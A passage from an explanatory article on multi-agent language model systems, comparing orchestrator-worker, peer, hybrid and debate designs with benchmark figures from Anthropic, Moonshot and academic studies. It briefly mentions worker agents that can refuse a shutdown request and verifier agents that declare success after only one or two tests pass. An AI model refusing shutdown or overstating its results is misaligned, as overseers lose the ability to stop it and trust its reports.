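# Orchestrator-worker and peer architectures in multi-agent language model systems

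## How teams of language model agents are organized

A multi-agent language model system is software in which several copies of a language model work on one task. Companies use such systems to write programs, search the web and analyse financial filings. In some systems, one copy plans the work and directs the rest. In others, no copy is in charge, and the copies divide the task or exchange arguments until their answers match. Some engineers reject both designs and give the whole task to a single copy. Engineers disagree about these designs mostly because a language model can work only with the text in its input.

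### Models, context and agents

A language model is a program that continues text, which it reads and writes in short fragments called tokens. One token is about four characters, or three quarters of an English word, according to an OpenAI rule of thumb cited on the reference site PhyseaWiki. Cost is usually measured in tokens.

Training sets a language model's weights, the numbers that determine how it continues a text, and ordinary use does not change them. Information specific to a task therefore has to be in the context window, the limited amount of text the model can take into account at one time. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* compares the window to a working memory. Instructions, the conversation so far, documents and the model's own output all take up room in it. Anthropic's recent Claude models have a window of one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, and its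 other models have 200,000 tokens.

A large context window helps less than its size suggests, because models recall its contents less accurately as it fills. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* attributes this partly to the way models relate every token to every other. A text of n tokens has n² of these relationships, so a text ten times as long has a hundred times as many. Models' training data also contains fewer very long texts than shorter ones.

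A tool is a function that the model can call, such as a web search or a command that runs a program. The model writes a request, the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the context window, and the model reads the result and chooses its next step. A model running in such a loop is an agent. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) formalize this loop in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. At step t, the agent has a history hₜ, which began with the task. The model picks an action based on that history, αₜ = π(hₜ). The environment, such as a website or a file system, returns an observation, oₜ = E(αₜ). The software then appends both to the history, hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (αₜ, oₜ), and shortens the history if it no longer fits in the window.

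Copies of one model have the same weights, and so the same general knowledge and habits, but each has its own history. If one copy reads a contract and another reads a spreadsheet, the second has no information about the contract until it receives text about it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a new team member loads the project's standing instructions and a starting message from the lead agent, but not the lead's conversation history, according to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*. Messages between agents are nearly always compressed versions of what the sender has read. Kim and colleagues call the resulting effort and loss of information a "coordination tax".

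### Why anyone uses more than one

One reason to use several agents is that each has its own context window. Five agents with windows of 200,000 tokens can hold a million tokens between them, though no single agent sees it all. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* describes long sessions in which every file and tangent stays in the window, slowing the agent down and raising its cost. Giving a search to a second agent keeps this material out of the first one's window. The second agent may go through tens of thousands of tokens and, by Anthropic's account, often returns a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. The case for a second agent is weaker than this suggests, because a single agent can also summarise its own history and continue from the summary, or keep notes in a file and reread them later. Both methods lose detail, as does a second agent's summary.

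Using several agents can also reduce waiting time. If three pieces of research take 10, 10 and 25 minutes, one agent needs 45 minutes, while three agents working at once need 25, plus the time needed to divide the work and merge the results. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) warns that unless the developer arranges for helpers to run in parallel, they run one after another, and the team costs more and finishes no sooner than a single agent.

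People also use multiple agents to check work. In the simplest version, one agent produces a draft, another checks it against stated criteria, and the draft goes back with comments until it passes or the attempts run out. The criteria matter because a checker asked only whether the draft is good tends to approve it. For faults with an unknown cause, Anthropic suggests giving rival explanations to several agents and having them try to disprove one another, because a single agent tends to find one plausible explanation and stop looking.

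### One report, five architectures

Suppose a report compares the revenue growth of companies A, B and C, and each company's filings run to 60,000 tokens. B closes its books in June, while A and C close theirs in December, so B's latest annual figure covers a different twelve months. Kim and colleagues define five architectures that differ in which agent is in a position to notice this mismatch.

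In a **single-agent** system, one agent reads all three sets of filings in turn, makes every decision and writes the report. No information is lost in messages between agents, because there are none. When the agent makes the comparison, the line about June is still in its context window, along with 180,000 tokens of other material, unless the software has cut the early part of the history to make room. Even if the line is still there, the agent may miss it.

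**Independent agents.** Each company goes to a separate agent, and the agents do not communicate. Somebody sets the assignments beforehand and a final step combines the outputs, but nobody steers the work in between. In the version that Kim and colleagues test, the final step strings the outputs together without comparing them or taking a vote, so that any gain must come from parallel work alone. The agent on B may well report its growth figure correctly and leave June out, since nothing in its own window makes June unusual. The reader then gets three accurate numbers that do not belong side by side. (Other designs put the same question to every agent and take the commonest answer, which suits a sum better than a report.)

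**Orchestrator with workers.** The orchestrator, or lead agent, divides the task, writes an instruction for each worker, reads the results and composes the report. It has authority over the workers, which exchange messages only with it. Detail can be lost in both directions, because the instruction omits most of what the orchestrator has read and the worker's summary omits most of what the worker has read. If the instruction asked for reporting periods, the worker reports June. If it did not, the orchestrator may still notice that B's figures look odd and send the worker out again, which a step that only joins texts cannot do. When one worker finds something that matters to another, the orchestrator has to pass it on. Anthropic gives the example of a code review in which the agent checking security finds a flaw that also affects the agent checking the program's overall design. The orchestrator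 has to recognise the connection and relay the finding, and critical details are often lost after several such handoffs.

In a peer architecture, no agent is in charge. The agents send one another their findings and revise over several rounds until they agree. In the procedure known as debate, agents answer the same question separately, read each other's answers and then revise their own. Suppose three agents each study a different company's filings. If the agent on company B sees that the other two are reporting calendar years, it can tell them at once that its own figures cover a different period. However, each agent still knows about the other companies' filings only through messages, and no agent is responsible for deciding when the report is finished. Anthropic describes how peers working in a shared file can keep replying to each other's findings, using tokens without making progress.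 The remedy is to set a stopping rule in advance, such as a time limit or a set number of rounds without new findings.

A **hybrid** team has an orchestrator but also lets the workers talk to one another. The orchestrator assigns the companies and writes the report, while the agents assigned to companies A and B settle the question of reporting periods between themselves. The orchestrator may learn what they decided but not why. Claude Code's agent teams work this way.

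### Counting the links

A system's topology is the pattern of which agents can send messages to which others. An orchestrator with n workers needs n links, one to each worker. If n peers can all message each other, each has n − 1 partners, and because each link connects two agents, there are n(n − 1)/2 links in total. A hybrid in which an orchestrator's workers can also all message each other has both sets of links.

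| Architecture | Links | n = 4 | n = 100 | Model calls grow with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0 | – | – | k |
| Independent agents | n, used once at the end | 4 | 100 | n × k |
| Orchestrator with n workers | n | 4 | 100 | r × n × k |
| n peers, all talking | n(n − 1)/2 | 6 | 4,950 | d × n × k |
| Hybrid, all side channels open | n + n(n − 1)/2 | 10 | 5,050 | (r + p) × n × k |

The last column follows Kim and colleagues. In it, k is the largest number of steps an agent may take, r the number of rounds the orchestrator runs, d the number of debate rounds, and p the number of rounds in which workers communicate with each other. An orchestrator and a group of peers come out about the same by this measure if they run for the same number of rounds, but the links between agents change how much each agent has to read.

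If 100 peers each write a 500-token message and read all the others, each agent reads 49,500 tokens per round, for a total of 4.95 million across the group. An orchestrator that receives 500-token reports from 100 workers reads 50,000 tokens, about as much as one peer, while each worker reads a single instruction. The orchestrator therefore spares the other agents most of the reading, but all the reports have to fit in its context window. If the workers send 1,500-token reports, the orchestrator receives 150,000 tokens in one round, which fills three quarters of a 200,000-token window.

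A shared file reduces the number of channels among peers, since each agent needs a connection only to the file. It reduces the amount agents read only if they look up just the parts they need.

### Authority and communication

Discussions of "centralized" and "decentralized" agents often conflate authority (who sets the tasks, accepts the results and decides when to stop) with information (who can tell what to whom). Kim and colleagues distinguish the two as coordination and communication, and they chose their four team designs by varying whether a team has an orchestrator and whether its members can talk directly to each other. Independent agents have neither feature, workers under an orchestrator have only the orchestrator, peers have only direct communication, and hybrids have both.

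Information can also pass through a central router that, unlike a lead agent, assigns no work. In this design, called a message bus, agents announce events and subscribe to the kinds that concern them, and the router delivers each announcement to the subscribers. Anthropic points out that everything stops if the router fails, just as when an orchestrator fails, whereas agents that share a file can carry on after losing any one of them.

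A lead agent can have only partial control over its workers, so a diagram that puts it at the top can overstate its authority. In Claude Code teams, as Anthropic documents them, one session is the lead from start to finish, and only the lead can manage the team. But workers may pick their next task from a shared list without asking, and a worker asked to shut down can refuse and explain why. When a worker submits a plan for approval, the software immediately approves it in the lead's name, without the lead's review.

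An architecture's name is also an unreliable guide to how its agents communicate. In Claude Code, "agent teams" consist of workers that message one another directly, but in Anthropic's 2026 coordination guide, the same term refers to workers that cannot easily share what they find while working.

A role-based team gives its agents fixed jobs, such as designer, programmer and tester, usually by giving the same model different instructions. These roles do not determine which agent is in charge or which agents talk to each other. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats roles, communication and orchestration as distinct parts of a design, and the role-based teams it describes are organized in different ways. In CAMEL, an early system, one copy of a model plays a user and another plays an assistant, and the two interact symmetrically. ChatDev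 and MetaGPT imitate software companies, and the survey classes both as hybrids because a central set of operating procedures constrains agents that otherwise carry out their own parts. A planner that issues instructions to an executor is closer to an orchestrator. In Claude Code, a developer can define a role once, such as a security reviewer, and use it either as a helper that reports to the main agent or as a team member that can message the others.

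### Three positions

The argument for a lead agent is that one agent can see the whole task. Anthropic advises most developers who have decided on several agents to start with an orchestrator, saying that it handles the widest range of problems with the least coordination. Those who favour peers reply that a lead agent is also a bottleneck, and that findings should go straight to the agents that can use or challenge them. A third camp would rather not divide the context at all. Cognition, which builds a programming agent, argued for this in 2025 with a few toy examples. LangChain's *how and when to build multi agent systems* sums up the argument: using several agents makes it harder to ensure that each has the context it needs.

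A team of agents usually uses more tokens than a single agent, so its better result may come only from the extra computation. Defenders of the single agent therefore ask for a matched budget, in which both sides may use the same amount. For example, three agents sharing 30 steps get ten each, and those steps must also cover their coordination overhead, the extra work a team does compared with one agent on the same task.

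The task matters as well. The company report is decomposable, meaning its parts can be done separately and only the comparison needs all three. Repairing a program is sequential when every fix depends on the result of the last test, and it is much less clear what a second agent would do besides wait for the first. People who have worked mainly with one kind of task can easily form the opposite view of teams from people who have worked mainly with the other.

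A team's organization also affects how errors spread. A lead may catch a worker's error before it reaches the report, or pass its own error to every worker in the first instruction. Peers may correct one another or persuade one another to abandon a right answer. Researchers describe the net effect as error amplification, how much more error a team produces than a single agent, and they measure it in more than one way. Team size matters too, since an arrangement that suits four agents may fail in a swarm, a project with tens to thousands of agents.

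The remaining dispute is over how much it matters that the agents are copies of the same model. Shared weights may help them anticipate and understand one another. But they also make correlated errors likely, which are mistakes that several agents make together because they share a model or have read the same text. If every copy takes "fiscal year" to mean the calendar year, the agents on A, B and C will all overlook June, and a lead running on the same model may do the same.

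## The case for a lead agent that directs workers

The main argument for a lead agent is that it has the user's request, the plan and every worker's result, so it can notice when the combined results do not meet the request. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm*, a help page for its Kimi models, compares the lead to a coach who sees the big picture and the workers to players who each have one job.

This division also keeps each worker's context small. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes a customer-support agent that must look up an order while diagnosing a technical fault. The order history adds more than 2,000 tokens to the agent's context window, nearly all of them useless for the diagnosis. If a separate agent does the lookup, the support agent receives only 50 to 100 tokens. Anthropic recommends the split when a side task produces more than 1,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant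 to the main task, and when the developer can state beforehand what the worker should extract. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because in the report on companies A, B and C, for example, a lead that had not identified reporting periods as relevant could not have told its workers to extract them.

Tools and instructions take up context too. According to Anthropic, an agent with 20 or more tools often struggles to pick the right one. Some instructions also conflict. For example, a support agent should be patient and empathetic, while a code reviewer should be precise and critical. Separate workers can each have a short list of tools and one set of instructions, but the lead then has to send each request to the right worker and may pick the wrong one.

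A lead can also hold back a result until another agent has checked it. Anthropic reports that a worker that only verifies does well across many kinds of task, because it needs only the finished work, the criteria and the means to test it, so little context is lost in the handoff. Its most serious fault is declaring success after one or two tests pass, so Anthropic tells developers to explicitly require the full test suite. More capable leads, such as Claude Opus 4.5, can increasingly judge their workers' output without a separate verifier.

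The last part of the argument concerns responsibility. One agent assigned the work, accepted the results and wrote the answer, so there is an obvious place to look when the answer is bad. Moonshot advertises "clear accountability", but in the narrower sense that training can attribute a failure to the lead. A team with a clearly responsible lead can still be hard to supervise. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how developers train agent teams, cites a warning in Anthropic's safety framework that subagents make it harder for users to understand and steer a job while it is running.

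### How Anthropic's Research system works

Anthropic's Research feature answers questions by searching the web and a user's connected documents. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes how it works. One of the company's test questions asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500.

The lead agent first writes a plan that assesses how complex the question is, which tools fit, how many workers it needs and what each should do. It saves the plan to a memory outside its context window because the system cuts off the window at 200,000 tokens. If the lead lost the plan partway through, it would have no record of what it had assigned or why.

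Next, the lead creates the workers, usually three to five at once. In a prompt quoted by Simon Willison (2025), Anthropic instructs the lead to start several workers in parallel, typically three, unless the question is straightforward, and to leave long series of tool calls to the workers. For the board members, the lead could give each worker its own group of companies.

Each worker searches in its own context window, with instructions to start with short, broad queries and then narrow them. After each result, it assesses the quality, looks for gaps and adjusts the next query. When it finishes, it sends the lead a summary of its findings. Anthropic calls search a form of compression, and the workers do most of that compression before anything reaches the lead.

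The lead combines the workers' reports and decides whether they are enough. If not, it can revise its strategy and create more workers. Once it has enough, it passes the findings to a separate citation agent, which searches the documents and the draft report for the passage that supports each claim. The user then receives the report with its citations. Matching claims to passages is a weaker check than asking whether the sources are right.

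### What the 90.2% figure can show

On an internal evaluation, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 workers outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. On a task that involved finding board members, the team succeeded, while the single agent searched slowly, one item at a time, and failed to find them.

Anthropic published the difference but neither score. If 90.2% is a relative gain, as the wording suggests, the score could have risen from 10 to 19 points or from 40 to 76. On a scale that ends at 100, the single agent could then have scored at most about 53, since 53 × 1.9 is about 100, so it did rather badly on these questions. Anthropic says its teams do especially well on questions that branch into several independent directions.

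The team also used more tokens. In Anthropic's data, a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, or nearly four times as many as the single agent. Anthropic's later guidance says that multi-agent systems use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent for equivalent tasks.

Because this test did not match token budgets, it compares two products as their developer would run them. Anthropic needed this comparison before shipping one of them, and the gap is too large to dismiss. Stronger workers cannot explain it, because Sonnet 4 is a smaller model than Opus 4. But the test does not separate the benefit of having a lead from the benefit of using more tokens, or from that of the months spent tuning the team's prompts. Separating them would also require running a single agent with the team's token budget, and a set of workers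 with no lead. Later matched-budget studies and the comparison by Kim and colleagues separate effects of this kind.

Anthropic attributes much of the advantage to using more tokens. In its analysis of results on BrowseComp, a benchmark that tests whether agents can find obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised the figure to 95%.

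Anthropic takes this as support for its design, since several context windows let a system use more tokens productively than one window can. But the finding could also support using a single agent. If performance depends mostly on token use, one agent that uses as many tokens, clearing or summarizing its history as it goes, might get most of the gain. The 80% figure fits both readings because it relates performance to tokens without showing what happens when one agent uses them instead of several. It is also a correlation, and an agent may use more tokens because its search is going well. Anthropic also found that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the older model's token budget did, which suggests that tokens are not interchangeable.

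### Where delegation went wrong

Early versions of Research delegated badly. The lead agent sometimes created 50 workers for a simple question. Agents searched endlessly for sources that did not exist, kept searching when they already had enough, and distracted one another with constant updates.

Many of the failures began with the lead's instructions to its workers. At first Anthropic let the lead send short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker looked into the 2021 shortage of chips for cars, while two others both investigated the supply chains of 2025. All three had followed the instruction, but it gave them only four words of context, while the lead had the whole question. Anthropic now has the lead give every worker an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries.

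Agents had been poor at judging how many workers a task needed, so the engineers wrote a scale into the lead's prompt. Finding a simple fact needs one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls. A direct comparison may need two to four workers with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research more than ten workers with clearly separate responsibilities.

The lead was little help with faults that all the workers shared. Human testers noticed that the early agents kept choosing websites written to rank highly in search engines over academic papers and personal blogs by people who knew the subject. Comparing the workers' reports would not have exposed this, because every worker made the same choice. Anthropic reduced the problem by adding advice on source quality to the prompts. It also had an agent test faulty tools dozens of times and rewrite their descriptions, after which other agents finished tasks with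 those tools in 40% less time.

The engineers had not solved the delays caused by slow workers. The lead starts a group of workers and waits for all of them to finish, so one slow search can hold up the whole system. Meanwhile, the lead cannot redirect a worker that has gone off track, and the workers cannot coordinate with each other. Letting the lead act while workers are still running would fix this, but it would make it harder to merge results, keep the agents' information consistent and stop errors from spreading. In 2025 Anthropic expected the benefits to outweigh these difficulties as models took on longer tasks.

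Running workers and tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions, compared with an earlier version of the system that searched sequentially. In later guidance, however, Anthropic says that teams often take longer overall than a single agent because they do much more work, and that their main benefit is thoroughness.

The later guidance also changes the advice on how to divide a task. Anthropic recommends splitting it by the information each part requires. Research on Asian markets and research on European markets can go to different workers, but the agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, because it has already read what they depend on. Developers tend to split tasks by type of work instead, with separate agents to plan, write, test and review a program. In an experiment with such a team, the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work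 itself. A worker that produces something long, such as a program or a data set, can save it to a file and send the lead a reference, so that the lead does not have to repeat it.

### Training a model to delegate

Anthropic's remedies are mostly management rules that engineers wrote into prompts. Moonshot tried to have a model learn such rules through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes the choices behind high-scoring attempts more likely. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on a model that Moonshot released in January 2026, describes the method. Of the industrial systems that Zhang surveyed up to May 2026, this was the only one whose maker disclosed training the orchestrator.

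Moonshot's Agent Swarm is an orchestrator with workers, however many workers it runs. *SwarmBench* (2026), which tests how well models perform as orchestrators, also uses "swarm" in this sense. In its formal definition, the orchestrator creates workers during the task and chooses each one's role, underlying model, tools and starting context, any of which a badly trained orchestrator can get wrong.

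Only the orchestrator learns. The workers run on fixed snapshots of the model from earlier in training. The Kimi Team froze the workers because the final result is poor evidence of how well each agent did. A wrong answer may come from a bad plan or from one worker out of twenty that misread a page, and several workers may have been careless even when the answer is right. If every agent learned from the final score, training would often reward or penalize the wrong ones. With the workers frozen, the orchestrator treats their reports like any other outside information, such as search results, and learns to get good answers from the workers it has. To save computation, the team began with small models as workers and moved to larger ones later.

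**The reward.** For a task x and a solution y, the orchestrator's reward during training is

r(x, y) = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf(x, y)

The last term, r_perf, scores the solution. On its own it can lead to what the Kimi Team calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator learns to do everything itself. An orchestrator that delegates badly at first scores worse when it delegates, so it stops before it has had enough practice to improve. The term r_parallel counters this by rewarding the orchestrator for creating workers. Because the orchestrator could collect that reward by creating many workers with nothing useful to do, r_finish rewards it for assigned subtasks that the workers complete. This safeguard is imperfect, since a pointless subtask can also be easy to complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero over the course of training, so by the end the reward depends only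 on the quality of the solution.

**The limit on time.** Moonshot restricts the length of a run by counting critical steps, which measure the longest chain of work that has to happen in order:

CriticalSteps = Σₜ ( S_main⁽ᵗ⁾ + maxᵢ S_sub,i⁽ᵗ⁾ )

At each stage t, the formula adds the orchestrator's own steps to those of the slowest worker. Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start three workers, which need 8, 12 and 30 steps, and one more to write the answer. The agents take 52 steps in all, but only 1 + 30 + 1 = 32 are critical. If the orchestrator splits the longest job between two workers with 15 steps each, the critical steps fall to 17. Adding workers to the shorter jobs brings no benefit, because the number of critical steps stays the same.

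Critical steps measure time, not total computation, so two systems compared at equal critical steps can use very different amounts of computation. In the same example, the orchestrator could add ten more workers with 15 steps each, which would raise the total from 52 steps to 202 but leave the critical steps at 17.

The training tasks also favoured delegation, because Moonshot wrote them so that a single agent would struggle to finish within its limits. They involved searches across many independent sources, questions with several branches of reasoning, long documents, or large batches of downloads. The prompts never told the model to work in parallel, but both accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose during training.

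### What the trained orchestrator gained

The Kimi Team compared a single K2.5 agent with the swarm on three benchmarks. WideSearch tests how well a system collects many facts from many sources, and its score drops when the system misses correct items or includes wrong ones. Swarm Bench is Moonshot's own set of large jobs, such as reading more than 100 documents or writing more than 100,000 words.

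| Benchmark | One K2.5 agent | K2.5 Agent Swarm | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 | 17.8 |
| BrowseComp, single agent clears its history | 74.9 | 78.4 | 3.5 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | 79.0 | 6.3 |
| Swarm Bench | 41.6 | 58.3 | 16.7 |

The second row matters most for the argument about lead agents. In the first row, the single agent has no way to manage a context window that fills up. In the second, it discards its history and continues. This crude method gives the single agent 14.3 of the 17.8 points that the swarm gained. The Kimi Team replies, correctly, that the swarm still scores higher and needs far fewer critical steps, but parallel work is bound to do well on that second measure. The other large gain is on tasks that Moonshot designed to reward splitting the work.

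The advantage in speed is better supported. The Kimi Team measured how long each system needed to reach a given score on WideSearch. As the target rose from 30% to 70%, the single agent's time grew from about 1.8 to more than 7 times a fixed reference, while the swarm's stayed between 0.6 and 1.6. The swarm was 3 to 4.5 times as fast. This is consistent with Anthropic's remark that teams often take longer, because a team can reach a given score sooner but run longer in total if it keeps working after that.

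Published research has the least to offer on deciding when to stop. Zhang's survey divides an orchestrator's work into deciding when to create workers, who gets each task, how to communicate, how to combine results and when to stop. It found no explicit training method for the last of these.

### Products in late 2026

Moonshot AI has kept the design and enlarged it. Its January 2026 launch post, *Kimi K2.5*, gave a maximum of 100 workers and 1,500 coordinated steps. In April, Kimi K2.6 raised this to 300 workers and more than 4,000 tool calls. Agent Swarm now runs on Kimi K3, which appeared in July, but Moonshot has published no new capacity figures for that version, as KDnuggets' *I Tried Kimi Agent and Here's What I Found* notes. The newest model, K3.1 Pro, is K3 with further training, according to Franzen (2026) in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. Its announcement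 page still links to Agent Swarm showcases.

These maximums are limits on how many workers the software permits, and they give little evidence of what the additional workers contribute. In one of Moonshot's showcases, the task is to find the top three creators in each of 100 YouTube niches. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm* reports that the K2.5 orchestrator created 100 workers for this task. The current help page shows the same task with 300. Moonshot does not compare the lists of creators from the two runs, but it tells customers that a swarm uses significantly more of their credits than an ordinary agent.

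Anthropic sells several multi-agent arrangements. Its Research feature follows the orchestrator design. In Claude Code, the main agent can hand side tasks to subagents, each with its own tools and permissions, according to Anthropic's documentation. Claude Code also offers hybrid teams. Companies that do not want to build the coordination themselves can use Anthropic's hosted service, Claude Managed Agents, which includes orchestration of several agents.

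Zhang reports that OpenAI's launch material for the Codex app describes a "command center" for running parallel programming agents. That description could equally fit a person supervising several agents or a lead agent, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether it trains models to coordinate. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has used planners and workers on much larger projects.

| Product | Who assigns the work | Do workers talk to one another? |
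|---|---|---|
| Claude Research | Lead agent | No |
| Claude Code subagents | Main agent | No, they report back |
| Claude Code agent teams | Lead agent, or workers choose from a shared list | Yes |
| Kimi Agent Swarm | Trained orchestrator | No, results go to the orchestrator |

Single agents have also improved. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* reports a context window of one million tokens for K3, about four times the window that the Kimi Team used to test K2.5. Using that window without clearing its history, a single K3 agent scores 90.4 on BrowseComp, compared with 78.4 for the K2.5 swarm. The K3 score is a Moonshot figure that the reference site Agentpedia reproduces. A K3 swarm may do better still, but on this benchmark half a year of model progress raised the score more than adding workers to K2.5 had.

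## The case for peers: debate and role-based teams

Supporters of peer architectures see a lead agent as a bottleneck whose mistakes affect the whole team. They prefer that agents of equal standing read one another's work, so any agent can catch a mistake.

They also expect several agents to approach a problem from different angles, even if all of them are copies of one model. A model's output is partly random, so copies often answer the same question differently. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, compare consulting several copies to solving an exam problem in two ways or checking a biography against several sources, where agreement is a reason for confidence and disagreement shows what to recheck. In their experiments, copies tended to disagree when the model was unsure of a fact, although each copy reported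 high confidence when asked directly.

### How a debate works

Du and colleagues introduced the debate procedure. After the agents have answered separately, the software shows each one the others' answers and reasoning and prompts it for an updated answer. This step repeats for a set number of rounds. The agents usually converge, and in later studies a majority vote settles any remaining disagreement.

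One of their examples is a school mathematics problem. A chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies, and the agents must find the total number of gems. The second agent finds the correct answer at once, 175 + 140 + 280 = 595. The first agent sets up the wrong equation, guesses that there are 40 rubies and answers 225. After reading the other solution, it accepts that there are 140 rubies but wrongly subtracts 35 from the emeralds, which gives 560. After another round it agrees on 595.

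A vote on the two opening answers would have been a tie, so the discussion helped. But in its last message, the first agent only agrees and doesn't redo the sum. It may have deferred to its peer without finding its own mistake.

The main experiments used three agents, two rounds and GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, or of correct facts for the biographies.

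| Task | One agent | One agent that reviews its answer | Vote of three | Debate of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0 | 72.1 | 69.0 | 81.8 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 77.0 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 63.9 | 57.7 | – | 71.1 |
| Biographies of computer scientists | 66.0 | 68.3 | – | 73.8 |
| Valid chess moves | 29.3 | 38.8 | – | 45.2 |

Debate scored highest on every task, but its lead over voting is clear only in arithmetic. In school mathematics, the lead was four points on 100 problems, within the margin of error. Voting also took less computation, since each voter answered once and each debater at least twice. Du and colleagues left voting out of the last three tasks because they found the answers hard to compare. That is a good reason for biographies but not for MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which later researchers used voting without difficulty.

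Some debates reached a correct answer that none of the models had given at first, which a vote could not have done. In one example, ChatGPT and Google's Bard had to work out how long a 200-gigabyte download would take if it had to restart from the beginning after an interruption. ChatGPT first answered 120 minutes and Bard 100, both wrong. After reading Bard's answer, ChatGPT gave the correct one, 160 minutes.

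These results are now mainly of historical interest. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini, a small model, answered 93.2% of a sample of GSM8K questions correctly on its own, more than the three debaters of 2023 managed together. The debate procedure is still used, but debaters still sometimes converge on a wrong answer and confidently affirm it, a weakness that Du and colleagues reported themselves.

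### Debate against voting

Critics suspect that debate works mostly because it asks the model several times. If so, it should do no better than self-consistency, which samples one model repeatedly and takes the most common answer. *Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2023) compared three kinds of debate with self-consistency and other methods on seven sets of questions, three of them medical, mostly using GPT-3.5. No method was best on every set, and debate did not reliably beat the alternatives. Medprompt, which gives the model worked examples and combines several independent answers, did best overall.

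Debate was also unusually sensitive to its settings. In one version, an "angel" agent proposes an answer, a "devil" opposes it and a judge decides. This version did worst of all at first. Smit and colleagues then told the agents what percentage of the time to agree, and at 90% it became the best method on the main medical test. On trick questions whose obvious answer is wrong, more disagreement helped instead. The tuned setting carried over to GPT-4 but not to Mixtral, a model from another company.

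Smit and colleagues conclude that debate may be hard to tune rather than inherently worse. That is fair, but the need for tuning also weakens the original argument for debate. On medical questions, the devil's advocate that worked best hardly ever objected, and a developer would have to know the kind of question in advance to tune the debate for it.

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the effect of voting from the effect of discussion. They gave questions from seven benchmarks to five copies of a model and compared the majority answer before discussion with the majority answer after it. The table shows average accuracy in percent for two small open models.

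| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Peer debate, two rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Peer debate, five rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Debate through a central agent, two rounds | 65.5 | 60.9 |

Voting beat every form of debate on average, and longer debates between peers did worse than shorter ones. For Qwen, however, most of the gap comes from the arithmetic benchmark, where voting was right 99% of the time and two-round debate 76%. Without arithmetic, Qwen averages 73.2 with voting and 73.4 with debate, while Llama still scores about 2.5 points higher with voting.

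The last row offers some support for peers. In that version, a central agent merges all the agents' answers in each round, and the system does worse than either peer debate or a single agent. But the central agent does not divide the task or direct workers, so the result is weak evidence against an orchestrator.

### Why expected accuracy may not rise

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a model of what agents learn from one another. Each agent gives every possible answer a weight and picks each answer with a probability proportional to its weight. Suppose there are two answers, and five agents each give the right one a weight of 3 and the wrong one a weight of 2. Each agent is then right 60% of the time.

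Voting improves on this. If the five agents answer independently, at least three of them are right 68% of the time. The figure approaches 100% as more agents are added, as long as the right answer is the most likely one for each agent.

In a round of debate, each agent reads all five answers, including its own, and adds one to an answer's weight each time it appears:

new weights = old weights + number of agents giving each answer

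If four of the five answers are right, the weights become 7 and 3, and the agent's belief in the right answer rises to 70%. If two are right, the weights become 5 and 5, and its belief falls to 50%. On average three are right, which gives weights of 6 and 4, or 60% again. If pₜ is the belief in the right answer after round t, then E[pₜ | earlier rounds] = pₜ₋₁. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. Another example is a gambler's money in a fair game, which goes up and down while its expected value stays the same.

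In this model, discussion even makes the final vote slightly less accurate, because all five agents have read the same answers and are more likely to be right or wrong together. In the example, one round of debate lowers the vote's chance of being correct from 68% to 67%.

The theorem requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads, as it does for identical copies that all read one another. Choi and colleagues also prove a version for mixed groups, which tracks a collective measure. More importantly, the theorem assumes that agents count answers without judging the arguments for them, so a wrong answer is as persuasive as a right one. Supporters of debate reject this assumption because agents see one another's reasoning, and correct reasoning should persuade more often than flawed reasoning. If it does, expected accuracy rises. Whether agents can recognise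 the better argument is therefore an empirical question. In the tests by Choi and colleagues, the agents' average accuracy stayed almost flat from round to round, so these small models apparently could not.

Debate improves when something steers it towards correct answers. Choi and colleagues tried locking an agent's answer once it was right. After five rounds, accuracy on formal logic rose from 50% to 68%, but this method needs the answer key. In a practical version, agents keep their answer if it matches the previous round's majority. For Qwen, this raised the two-round average from 73.3% to 76.3%, still just short of the 76.9% from voting alone.

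### When agents give up correct answers

Wynn and colleagues found that debate can also move a group toward wrong answers. They formed ten groups of three agents, some using a single model and some a mix, from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B. Each group answered questions on common sense, exam subjects and school mathematics. The researchers compared each group's vote before the debate with its vote after two rounds.

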